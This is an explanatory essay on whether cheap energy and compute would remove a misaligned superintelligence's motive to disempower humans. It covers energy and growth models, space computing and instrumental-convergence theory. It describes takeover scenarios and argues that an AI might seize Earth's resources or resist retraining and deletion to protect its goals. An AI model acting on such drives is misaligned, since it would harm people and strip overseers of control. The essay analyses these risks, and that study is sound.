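# Does material abundance remove an advanced AI's incentive to disempower humans?

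## The claim and the premises it rests on

Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence start from the premise that an AI system pursuing a large goal can nearly always use more energy, computing power and raw material, and that humans live on top of a supply of all three. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the next step in the argument, which is that such a system would eventually divert resources away from human use, for instance by covering the planet with data centers and energy infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI named Consensus-1 spends about three months filling prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will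 We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay against forecasts of AI doom, with that passage.

A common reply to stories about AI disempowering humans is that they depend on scarcity. Once energy and computing power are cheap, the reply goes, an advanced AI will want nothing that humans have, so it will have no reason to take power from them. (Here, an AI "wants" something if its behavior reliably steers towards it, whether or not it has feelings.) This claim about incentives is appealing because, if it is true, abundance would protect humans even from an AI whose goals nobody managed to control.

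### Terms

*Abundance* means a state in which energy, compute (computing power) and materials cost very little per unit. Their supply can still be limited. In a rich city, for example, a glass of tap water costs almost nothing, even though the reservoir it comes from is finite.

An *incentive* is the gain that an agent expects from an action, by its own goals, over its best alternative. A shopkeeper who could make $100 by cheating a customer and $95 by dealing honestly has an incentive of $5 to cheat, not $100. If V stands for the value that the agent expects, with the costs and risks of a fight already subtracted, then

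incentive to take control = V(taking control) − V(best alternative).

Abundance could shrink this difference by making what humans hold less worth having, or by improving the alternative of getting supplies elsewhere. If the difference is zero or negative, the agent has no incentive to take control, however easily it could do so.

*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. It need not involve killing. People who lived comfortably under AI systems they could not overrule or switch off would still be disempowered. *Extinction*, the death of every human, is a narrower and more extreme outcome, and an argument that an AI has no reason to cause it may not show that the AI has no reason to disempower humans.

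A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Suppose developers want a system that makes hospital patients healthier, but training produces one that aims at good figures in the hospital's records. That system is misaligned, even though it has no ill will toward the patients. A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than any human at almost every intellectual task, from physics to military strategy. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Whether they are right is a separate question, because the claim about abundance assumes a misaligned superintelligence and concerns what it would gain by moving against humans.

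An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent has because it helps achieve other goals. An AI whose only aim was to prove theorems would still have a use for more computers. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) gives the examples of acquiring resources, keeping options open and resisting shutdown. Many writers on AI risk expect any sufficiently capable agent to have these drives.

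### Who argues from abundance

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the argument for years. In a June 2017 keynote to the AI for Good Global Summit, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would notice that most resources lie in space, beyond the "thin film of biosphere" that humans live in. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He expected AIs to set their own goals and go after the rest, travelling by radio at the speed of light and covering the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, where humans could not follow.

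In an interview with the consulting firm BCG the same year, Schmidhuber estimated that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, or a hundred times cheaper each decade. He also made an argument that does not depend on resources. Most beings, he said, are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can work with them or compete against them. Politicians pay attention to other politicians and frogs to other frogs, so he expects superintelligent AIs to pay attention mostly to other superintelligent AIs. Humans are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them all, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans.

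Schmidhuber's earlier remarks are harder to reconcile with this picture. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he predicted that many users would give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and that the laws of physics and the availability of physical resources would determine which of these AIs multiplied and came to dominate. On that account, AIs would compete for resources. The two positions are compatible if the competition takes place far from Earth, or at least where humans have nothing to lose.

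Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and often call themselves e/acc (for "effective accelerationism"), make the simplest version of the argument. Its best-known statement comes from an opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned against building superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he describes a common e/acc view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. He replies that an AI indifferent to humans would not give up even the small fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth. By his account, the post he was answering rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about humanity and relied only on the size of the solar system.

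In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, a personal blog post from September, Kornetzke (2026) asks why a machine would fight more than eight billion "territorial primates" over "one inhabited rock" when nearly everything else within its reach is empty. Kornetzke also argues that pessimists who imagine an AI able to escape containment, seize infrastructure and defeat governments cannot fairly hold its other abilities at a twenty-first-century level. Such an AI might well be able to manufacture things by itself, travel in space and find ways around the conflict that nobody has thought of.

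The academic paper *Reframing AGI Confrontation* addresses the similar question of why an advanced machine intelligence would need Earth at all in the long run. It describes a path in which an AI builds industry beyond Earth in stages until it no longer needs the planet. The harm from conflict and the AI's vulnerability to shutdown change along the way, and cooperation is most plausible early, while the AI still depends heavily on Earth.

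The argument does not require AI to leave Earth. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes that AI would be content with the planet's crust, mantle and core, which hold enormous amounts of matter and energy that humans barely use. AIs could buy uninhabitable land on the surface and use underground fusion reactors instead of human power grids. The paper concedes that early expansion might conflict with human infrastructure. It also suggests designing the AI's reward structure so that the AI prefers resources humans do not use. This safeguard goes beyond abundance because it changes the AI's preferences.

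The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, proposes a way for people to act on the idea. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, a post of 15 December, explains why he is not very afraid that a superintelligence will destroy humanity and what might lower the risk further. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* reproduces a substantial extract. Smith starts with the pessimists' question of why a superintelligence that could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals would leave any for humans. Part of his answer is that an AI able to edit its own wants could make itself content with less. He also argues that people should try to keep humans and AIs out of "actual, real competition over scarce resources". One way to do so, he suggests, is to speed up the development of outer space, which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to human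 bodies. Smith thus wants humans to prepare the way for AIs to move into space, whereas Schmidhuber forecasts that they will go of their own accord. Smith notes that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are among those already trying to put data centers there.

Smith has since grown more worried, mostly about other risks, but has kept his argument about motives. On 13 February 2026, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, wrote that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its control. Days later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explained that his fear of catastrophe had risen because a terrorist might use AI to design and release engineered viruses. He still expected that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. Soon afterwards he told the podcast host Liron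 Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that superintelligence has "so little reason to kill us". He put the overall risk of extinction or civilizational collapse at roughly 10 percent, mainly from powerful AI agents that carry out, or misread, human orders. His estimates for a superintelligence with its own aims stayed about the same, at 0.1 percent for extinction and perhaps 1 percent for collapse. By November, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted whether the debate over self-improving AI was the right one to have.

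Smith's posts also show that the argument from abundance is usually used to claim only that AI won't exterminate humans. He distinguishes AI that would kill humans from AI that would leave them "comfortably impotent", and he expects something like the second. His hopeful model is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilization and look after humans, who are no longer of much use. Schmidhuber told the 2017 summit that humans would not "stay the crown of creation". Both think a superintelligence probably won't exterminate people, but neither predicts that people will stay in charge. The claim that abundance prevents *disempowerment* therefore goes further than either of them does.

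### The four premises

At its strongest, the argument grants the pessimists nearly everything. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence exists, that it cares nothing for humans and that it could overpower them. An AI with that much industrial and scientific skill could also supply itself from places where nobody lives. There it would find vastly more energy than falls on Earth, whereas a war for Earth would put its existence at some risk for the sake of a tiny addition. By its own goals, then, it does better to leave humans alone. Getting from there to the conclusion that humans keep their power takes four premises:

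1. Energy and compute will be abundant.
2. Abundance will meet an AI's wants.
3. Scarce resources are the only motive for disempowering humans.
4. An AI without such a motive leaves humans in power.

The first two premises are that energy and compute are abundant and that this abundance meets the AI's wants. If both are true, the AI needs nothing that it would have to take from humans. The third premise is that an AI without this motive has no other motive to disempower humans. The fourth is that humans will keep their power if the AI has no motive to disempower them. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though humans might still keep their power for some other reason.

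For the argument to work, supplies must be cheap where the AI is and at the time when it could act. Sunlight in space is plentiful today, but it can't power an AI industry until someone has built the collectors, and an AI might become powerful well before then.

The claim that abundance will satisfy an AI can mean two things. In the stronger version, the AI reaches a point where more resources would add nothing. In the weaker version, it may still want more, but taking the humans' share is never worth the trouble. Kornetzke's question about the inhabited rock needs only the weaker version, because it compares a small gain with the dangers of a fight. The accelerationist argument, as Yudkowsky reports it, rests only on the size of the solar system, with no mention of a fight.

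The third premise requires scarcity to be the only motive for seizing power, not just the most common or obvious one. If there is any other motive strong enough to outweigh the risks, the argument fails, even if every material cost has fallen close to zero.

The last premise has to rule out more than a deliberate seizure of power. Humans could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it, for example by handing over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take any of them back. Schmidhuber's comparison with ants is a useful test of the premise, because ants have survived alongside humans in enormous numbers but have no say in where humans build roads.

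Thomas Hobbes's account of why people fight is relevant to the premise about motives. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he named three principal causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation. Abundance directly weakens only the motive of gain, since there is little point in robbing a neighbor of something that costs almost nothing. A neighbor can still be dangerous when goods are plentiful, and rivals can still compete for status. Hobbes was writing about humans, and AIs may not share their reasons for fighting. But anyone who holds that scarcity is the only motive for disempowering humans has to explain why neither safety nor reputation would motivate an AI that already had all the energy it could use.

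## How much energy and material an AI economy would use

The argument's first premise, that energy and compute will be abundant, is about price. But an AI's reason to leave human supplies alone depends on how much its industry would use and how much would remain for everyone else. We cannot infer these amounts from a low price, because buyers usually want more of a thing when it gets cheaper, sometimes so much more that total resource use rises.

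### Price and quantity

Economists describe the response of buyers with the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. For large changes, with the elasticity written as ε and assumed constant,

new quantity / old quantity = (old price / new price)^ε.

If the price falls tenfold and ε is 0.5, people buy about three times as much and spend less. If ε is 1, they buy ten times as much and spend the same. If ε is above 1, they buy more than ten times as much and spend more.

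Suppose a law firm pays an AI service $1 to check a contract and buys 1,000 checks a month. Each check uses 10 watt-hours of electricity, so the firm uses 10 kilowatt-hours a month. Better software cuts both the price and the electricity per check tenfold. At 10 cents a check, the firm buys 30,000 a month to cover every draft and attachment. Its monthly bill rises from $1,000 to $3,000, and its electricity use rises from 10 to 30 kilowatt-hours. The price elasticity of demand in this example is just under 1.5.

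The extra use that follows an efficiency gain is called the *rebound effect*. When it is larger than the original saving, as it is for the law firm, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons gave the example of the Scottish iron industry. The coal needed to make each ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, but total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because iron became cheaper and new buyers wanted it.

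The Jevons paradox does not always hold. Gillingham and colleagues (2013), in *The rebound effect is overplayed*, estimated that changes in behavior cancel only 5 to 30 percent of the expected savings from efficiency, and that the total canceled stays below about 60 percent once effects on the wider economy are included. A family with a more efficient boiler, for example, soon has all the warmth it wants. Much therefore depends on whether demand for machine thinking levels off as it gets cheaper, like demand for home heating, or keeps growing, like demand for iron after 1830.

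Growth in demand raises total electricity use sooner when electricity gets cheaper than when chips get more efficient, which matters for the argument from abundance. A more efficient chip uses less electricity on every task, so demand has to grow a good deal before total use rises. Cheaper electricity doesn't reduce the amount each task uses, so any growth in demand adds to the total.

### Cheaper thought, more electricity

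Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of compute fell a sixth as fast as the price of AI, and that the price of electricity fell a fifty-fourth as fast in the century up to 1973.

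*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the longer report, expresses the same trend as a fall of about 47 percent every quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a different method, puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the slower rates would be extraordinary for any other good.

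Buyers, however, have sought better performance rather than settling for a fixed level. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that pace it would spend about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

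Electricity use shows the same pattern. The International Energy Agency reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, these figures would imply that the number of tasks grew about fifteenfold.

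In fact, AI use shifted toward tasks that need more energy. A simple text query now takes very little power, and handling all the world's conventional internet searches that way would need less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume. Making a video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Models also got better in 2025, which would have raised demand even if prices had stayed the same, so that year's data can't give a clean estimate of elasticity. But how much the AI industry competes for power depends on its total use, whatever caused the increase.

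That total is still modest. In April, the IEA forecast that data centers of all kinds would increase their electricity use from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the 2030 figure slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes that figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or proposed. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use at about 28,600 TWh in 2025, with growth of 3.6 percent forecast for 2026. 1,000 TWh a year is an average of 114 billion watts, a little over half a percent of all the energy that humans use in any form.

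Most of the new supply will come from the fuels and grids that people already rely on. TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects natural gas to provide about 60 percent of data-center electricity in the United States by 2030, and coal to provide nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China. The agency expects renewables to cover about 70 percent in the European Union.

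More spending on AI does not immediately bring more energy, because the necessary infrastructure takes time to build. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise another 75 percent in 2026, but its forecast for 2030 hardly changed. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes bottlenecks lasting years in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Some American developers use gas generators on their own sites, but to cover the swings in an AI data center's load reliably, they have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site demands. Gas turbines are also scarce after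 orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

Machine thinking is becoming abundant, but several of its physical inputs are not. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that this gap will persist, with plentiful digital services and analysis by the end of the decade but slower progress in anything physical. It adds that digital success would create strong incentives, and extra resources, to overcome the physical bottlenecks. The shortages of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to supply in 2040.

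### Models of an economy run by machines

Estimates of AI's physical demand differ enormously depending on whether AI assists human workers or replaces them. The IEA, with help from the OECD, modeled the first case. It added up the productivity gains AI might bring task by task and estimated that the resulting economic growth would make world energy use in 2035 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Most of the economic growth is in knowledge-intensive services in high-income countries, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy.

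The economist Robin Hanson modeled an early version of the second case in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In an ordinary economy, the number of workers grows slowly, and giving each worker more machines brings diminishing gains. Once machines can do workers' jobs, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can build machines. Hanson's model predicts that growth rates then rise by a factor of ten or more, though human wages eventually fall. The model tracks labor and several kinds of capital but does not estimate energy or material use. His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) discusses some of these physical needs. It describes a hypothetical economy of software copies of human brains that doubles about every month and is concentrated in a few very dense cities, where land, power and cooling are major costs.

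In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), automation depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more chips. This loop is restrained mainly by *adjustment costs*, a penalty for investing quickly. For example, doubling the number of chip factories in one year costs more than doubling it over ten. The penalty represents the time needed to build, the same constraint that holds back data centers now.

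In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers an economy in which compute can do all the work that growth depends on. Output becomes proportional to compute, so the economy grows as fast as its stock of compute. Restrepo focuses on wages, but his result also implies that if output grows 30 percent a year, energy use must grow just as fast, except to the extent that each computation takes less energy.

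*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes three stages in which AI and robots could expand physical production. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, with the whole stock doubling about once a year using present-day physical technology. Finally, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Skilled workers are scarce in the first stage. Once robots replace them, growth is limited by how fast a factory can copy itself and by the things it cannot copy, such as land, ore and sunlight.

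Whether those constraints would stop growth depends on how easily other inputs can stand in for them. A common equation in growth economics, applied to machines M and a fixed supply of natural resources N, looks like this:

output = A × M^0.9 × N^0.1,

where A stands for the level of technology. Doubling the machines while resources stay fixed multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Such an economy would hardly notice the limit. But the equation also implies that a factory can make any amount of anything with a single watt, provided it has enough machines. If instead every machine needs a fixed amount of power, growth stops when the power runs out. Real economies lie somewhere between the two.

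*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for explosive growth and concludes that it is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The paper lists physical bottlenecks among the open questions. Slow growth fits the premise of material abundance better than fast growth does. In the faster scenarios, machines multiply until energy or land limits them, and whatever limits production becomes expensive. Energy in an AI economy could therefore be very cheap for a time, then become scarcer than it was before the cheap period.

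### How long the Earth would last

A short calculation shows how long such a period might be. Humans use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 8,500 times as much, which is why people describe solar energy as practically limitless. If use grows at a constant yearly rate g, the time it takes to reach a given level is

years = ln(level / 2 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g).

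Energy use would have to grow about 8,500-fold to equal all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. That would take about 95 years at 10 percent annual growth, or ln(8,500)/ln(1.1), and a little under 35 years at 30 percent.

Two other limits would come sooner, one of which is land. A large solar farm might average 20 watts per square meter, counting nights and clouds, which is high compared with existing farms. Covering all dry land with solar farms, including forests, fields and cities, would yield about 3 × 10¹⁵ watts.

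Heat is another constraint on how much energy an AI economy could use on Earth, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up warming their surroundings. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since the sunlight they collect would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion, fission, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add heat that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth. The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight it intercepts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Adding 1 percent to that would take 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times the power humans use today.

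The table gives the number of years it would take to reach each limit. The first column of times assumes all the energy comes from non-solar sources, and the second assumes it all comes from solar farms on land.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Solar farms cover all land | Use equals all intercepted sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (close to the recent pace) | 206 years | 253 years | 457 years |
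| 10% | 43 years | 53 years | 95 years |
| 30% | 16 years | 19 years | 34 years |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 6 years | 7 years | 13 years |

Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would average 2.3 watts per square meter, more than half the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. It would warm the planet by about 0.6°C if the only response were that a warmer Earth radiates more heat. With the climate feedbacks that amplify warming, the rise could eventually approach 2°C. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, the added heat would reach 10 percent of absorbed sunlight nine years later, about six times the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Cheap fusion would make this happen sooner. The scarce resource would then be the planet's capacity to shed heat, and computers can tolerate higher temperatures than people and crops can.

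Starting from a smaller base or making chips more efficient would each delay these dates by only about 20 years. If only data centers grew, from the 114 billion watts the IEA forecasts for 2030, they would need 54 years at 30 percent annual growth to match all intercepted sunlight, about 20 years longer than the economy as a whole. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), estimated that the standard type of chip can become about 200 times more efficient before reaching physical limits. If demand for computation grew 30 percent a year, a 200-fold gain would offset about 20 years of growth. New kinds of chip and better software could add to that, but each further doubling of efficiency would offset less than three years of growth.

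The weakest assumption is that growth continues. The world economy has never grown 30 percent a year, and growth could slow long before the oceans warmed, because investment stopped being profitable or because humans or AIs chose to stop it. The calculation does show, more narrowly, that energy can cost almost nothing per unit for decades and still run short within a lifetime, and an agent that plans that far ahead would know this.

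### Growing richer with less material

Economic growth would not threaten the supply of land or energy if it no longer required them. In a passage reproduced on Marginal Revolution, Smith argues that rich societies are already moving in this direction. He writes that their "consumption has dematerialized", meaning that purchases of goods have leveled off, spending has shifted to services, and people put less strain on the Earth's resources as they get richer. He suggests that if humans do this without being able to edit their own desires, an AI that could edit its desires might go much further.

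There is evidence for Smith's view. In *More from Less* (2019), Andrew McAfee showed that the United States' use of most of the metals and minerals it tracks had fallen from earlier peaks, even as its economy grew. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* also offers some support. It found that the world's net loss of forest fell from 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 4.1 million in the decade to 2025, and in Europe forests have been expanding.

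National figures can understate how much material rich countries use, though, because they leave out much of the material that goes into imports. A phone weighs under 200 grams when it arrives in Germany, and the ore, coal and rock used to make it are counted in another country's figures. A *material footprint* assigns all of that material to the final buyer. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated footprints for 186 countries in *The material footprint of nations* (2015) and found that a country with 10 percent more output has, on average, a footprint about 6 percent larger, so richer countries tend to use less material per dollar of output but more in total.

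*Global Resources Outlook 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme's resource panel, estimated that global material extraction also grew, from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to nearly 107 billion in 2024, and that the average person in a high-income country uses six times as much material as the average person in a low-income one. *Mapping the deforestation footprint of nations* (Hoang and Kanemoto, 2021) traced forest loss to the consumers of the goods behind it. It found that several rich countries had gained trees at home while their imports increased deforestation in the tropics. The average consumer in the G7 countries accounted for the loss of about four trees a year.

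Smith's claim is well supported if he means that material use grows more slowly than income and may flatten at a high level. His stronger statement, that people burden the Earth less and less as they get richer, does not fit the footprint data. Another weakness in the comparison with AI is that a leveling-off in consumption per person caps the total only if the population also levels off, as it has in many rich countries. Software can copy itself, so an AI population with modest needs per head could still double every year. The services that replace goods in a rich economy also increasingly run in data centers, where electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025.

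### Moving the load into space

If an AI economy could not reduce its energy use, it might be able to move that use into space. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get nearly constant sunlight and take up no land that people could use, and the waste heat radiates into space instead of warming the planet.

The first attempts at putting data centers in orbit are very small. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip that large data centers on the ground use by the tens of thousands. The same month Google announced Project Suncatcher and said it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. SpaceX proposed a much larger system in January 2026, when it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites.

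Physics doesn't rule out running large data centers in orbit. A data center drawing one gigawatt (a billion watts) would need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels, if the panels turn a quarter of the sunlight into power. It would also need a little over one square kilometer of radiators, since each side of a radiator at room temperature gives off only about 400 watts per square meter. These structures are large, but a swarm of satellites could divide them up.

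Getting data centers into orbit is the harder problem. Suppose a complete orbital data center weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt it used, which is less per kilowatt than today's communications satellites. One gigawatt would then weigh 10,000 tonnes, several times what all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching the IEA's 114 gigawatts would take hundreds of years. Launch prices matter just as much. Commercial prices have recently started at around $1,500 per kilogram, so lifting one gigawatt would cost at least $15 billion. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $2 billion.

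*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a paper from Google, estimated that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, it estimated, launching the power supply would cost about as much as a data center on the ground spends on energy. The comparison leaves out the chips, which cost the same in either place and are much harder to repair in orbit. In February 2026, Elon Musk gave a far earlier date, saying that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Musk runs SpaceX, which would sell the launches, and his estimate depends on its largest rocket, Starship, flying often and cheaply.

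In the long run, space would make far more energy and material available. An economy growing 30 percent a year would take 34 years to use as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth, and another 82 to use the Sun's whole output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. In the near term, orbital computing eases the pressure on grids and land, but satellites still need memory chips, advanced packaging, metals and rockets, all of which are produced on Earth.

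## Why more resources and control serve almost any goal

Energy can be cheap for decades and still run short, but this matters to humans only if an AI has a use for more of it. The usual argument that it would is that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Writers on AI risk call these instrumental goals *convergent* because agents with very different final goals would pursue them.

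### From any goal to the same means

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. A system can pursue its goals better if it understands and improves itself. Before rewriting its own code, it has reason to make those goals explicit, so it would express them as a *utility function*, a rule that scores each possible outcome. It would then guard that function against alteration, protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

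The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the reasoning into two theses. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might want nothing except paperclips. According to his *instrumental convergence thesis*, intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will nevertheless pursue similar intermediate ones. The argument then runs as follows:

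1. An AI chooses its actions by their expected effect on some final goal.
2. Certain things, such as energy, computers and its own survival, raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to get and keep those things, whatever its final goal is.
4. It will act on that reason unless something else it cares about outweighs it.

An AI's need for resources and control gives it a reason to disempower humans only if taking power from them is its best way to get or keep those things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even an AI that only calculated digits of π might see humans both as physical resources and as potential threats. Material abundance could weaken the AI's reason to use humans as resources, but it has much less bearing on whether they are a threat.

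### What abundance does to each goal

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals consists of survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Abundance affects them very unequally.

Material abundance most directly affects an AI's incentive to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions time, space, matter and energy, which an AI could use for extra hardware, backups and protection in pursuit of almost any goal. If an AI can easily get matter and energy elsewhere, it gains less by taking what humans have, and it gains nothing if its goal is limited and other supplies are already enough to meet it fully. Time is harder to make plentiful. An AI in a hurry may prefer an existing power station to a much larger one in orbit that would take ten years to build.

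Cheap hardware also makes survival easier. A fire in one data center poses little threat to an AI with copies in fifty. But the AI may still have reason to guard against a government that can order all fifty to delete it, because cheaper electricity does not reduce that government's authority.

Material abundance might even strengthen an AI's motive to keep its goals. If developers retrained a paperclip-making AI to destroy paperclips, the world would end up with fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change while it still wants paperclips. Retraining uses compute, so when compute is cheap, developers can afford to change an AI's goals more often.

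Better thinking and better technology are both forms of self-improvement. Cheap compute would let an AI run more experiments and train better successors without taking anyone's machines. But its developers might forbid it to change its own code, and that ban would remain even if chips were cheaper. Better technology also tends to create new uses for resources, as Jevons observed with cheaper iron in Scotland.

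### When an agent takes resources it could leave alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the verbal argument about resources into a mathematical model. The model's world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step a single agent acts in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is a sum of scores for the final states of the regions:

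U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent always carries out a plan with the highest possible total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score for that region.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan that may need resources at the start but later returns them and produces extra. Building a solar farm is one example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where humans live and can carry out a cheap lunch there using only resources it can spare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of the agent's best plans then extracts resources from the humans' region. If those resources would also let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts them. The result holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the humans' region, as long as its gain elsewhere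 exceeds the most it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy world in which each cell of a region holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disordered matter. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Spending one unit of energy turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its target regions.

Suppose each region has three cells. The target region starts as 000 and the humans' region as 101, which matters to the humans but not to the agent. Without the humans' cells, the agent has to burn one of its own zeros to turn another into a 1, so it can score at most 1. If it burns all three of the humans' cells, it can turn the target region into 111 and score 3.

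To bring abundance into the example, add an empty region, whose three cells matter to nobody. The table compares the agent's best scores.

| Regions besides the humans' | Best score leaving the humans' region alone | Best score using it |
|---|---|---|
| One target region | 1 | 3 |
| One target region and one empty region | 3 | 3 |
| Two target regions and one empty region | 4 | 6 |

With one target region and one empty region, abundance removes the incentive, because the empty region supplies all the energy that the agent can use. Adding another target region without enlarging the empty one brings the incentive back, because the incentive depends on supply relative to demand. Even when the agent has no incentive to burn the humans' cells, it loses nothing by burning them, so its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

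The model was partly a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can use the Earth's resources as well as the larger supplies elsewhere. Anyone who claims the agent would spare the Earth must show that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. But their answer also requires that the agent still has a use for more energy, which some defenders of the abundance argument deny.

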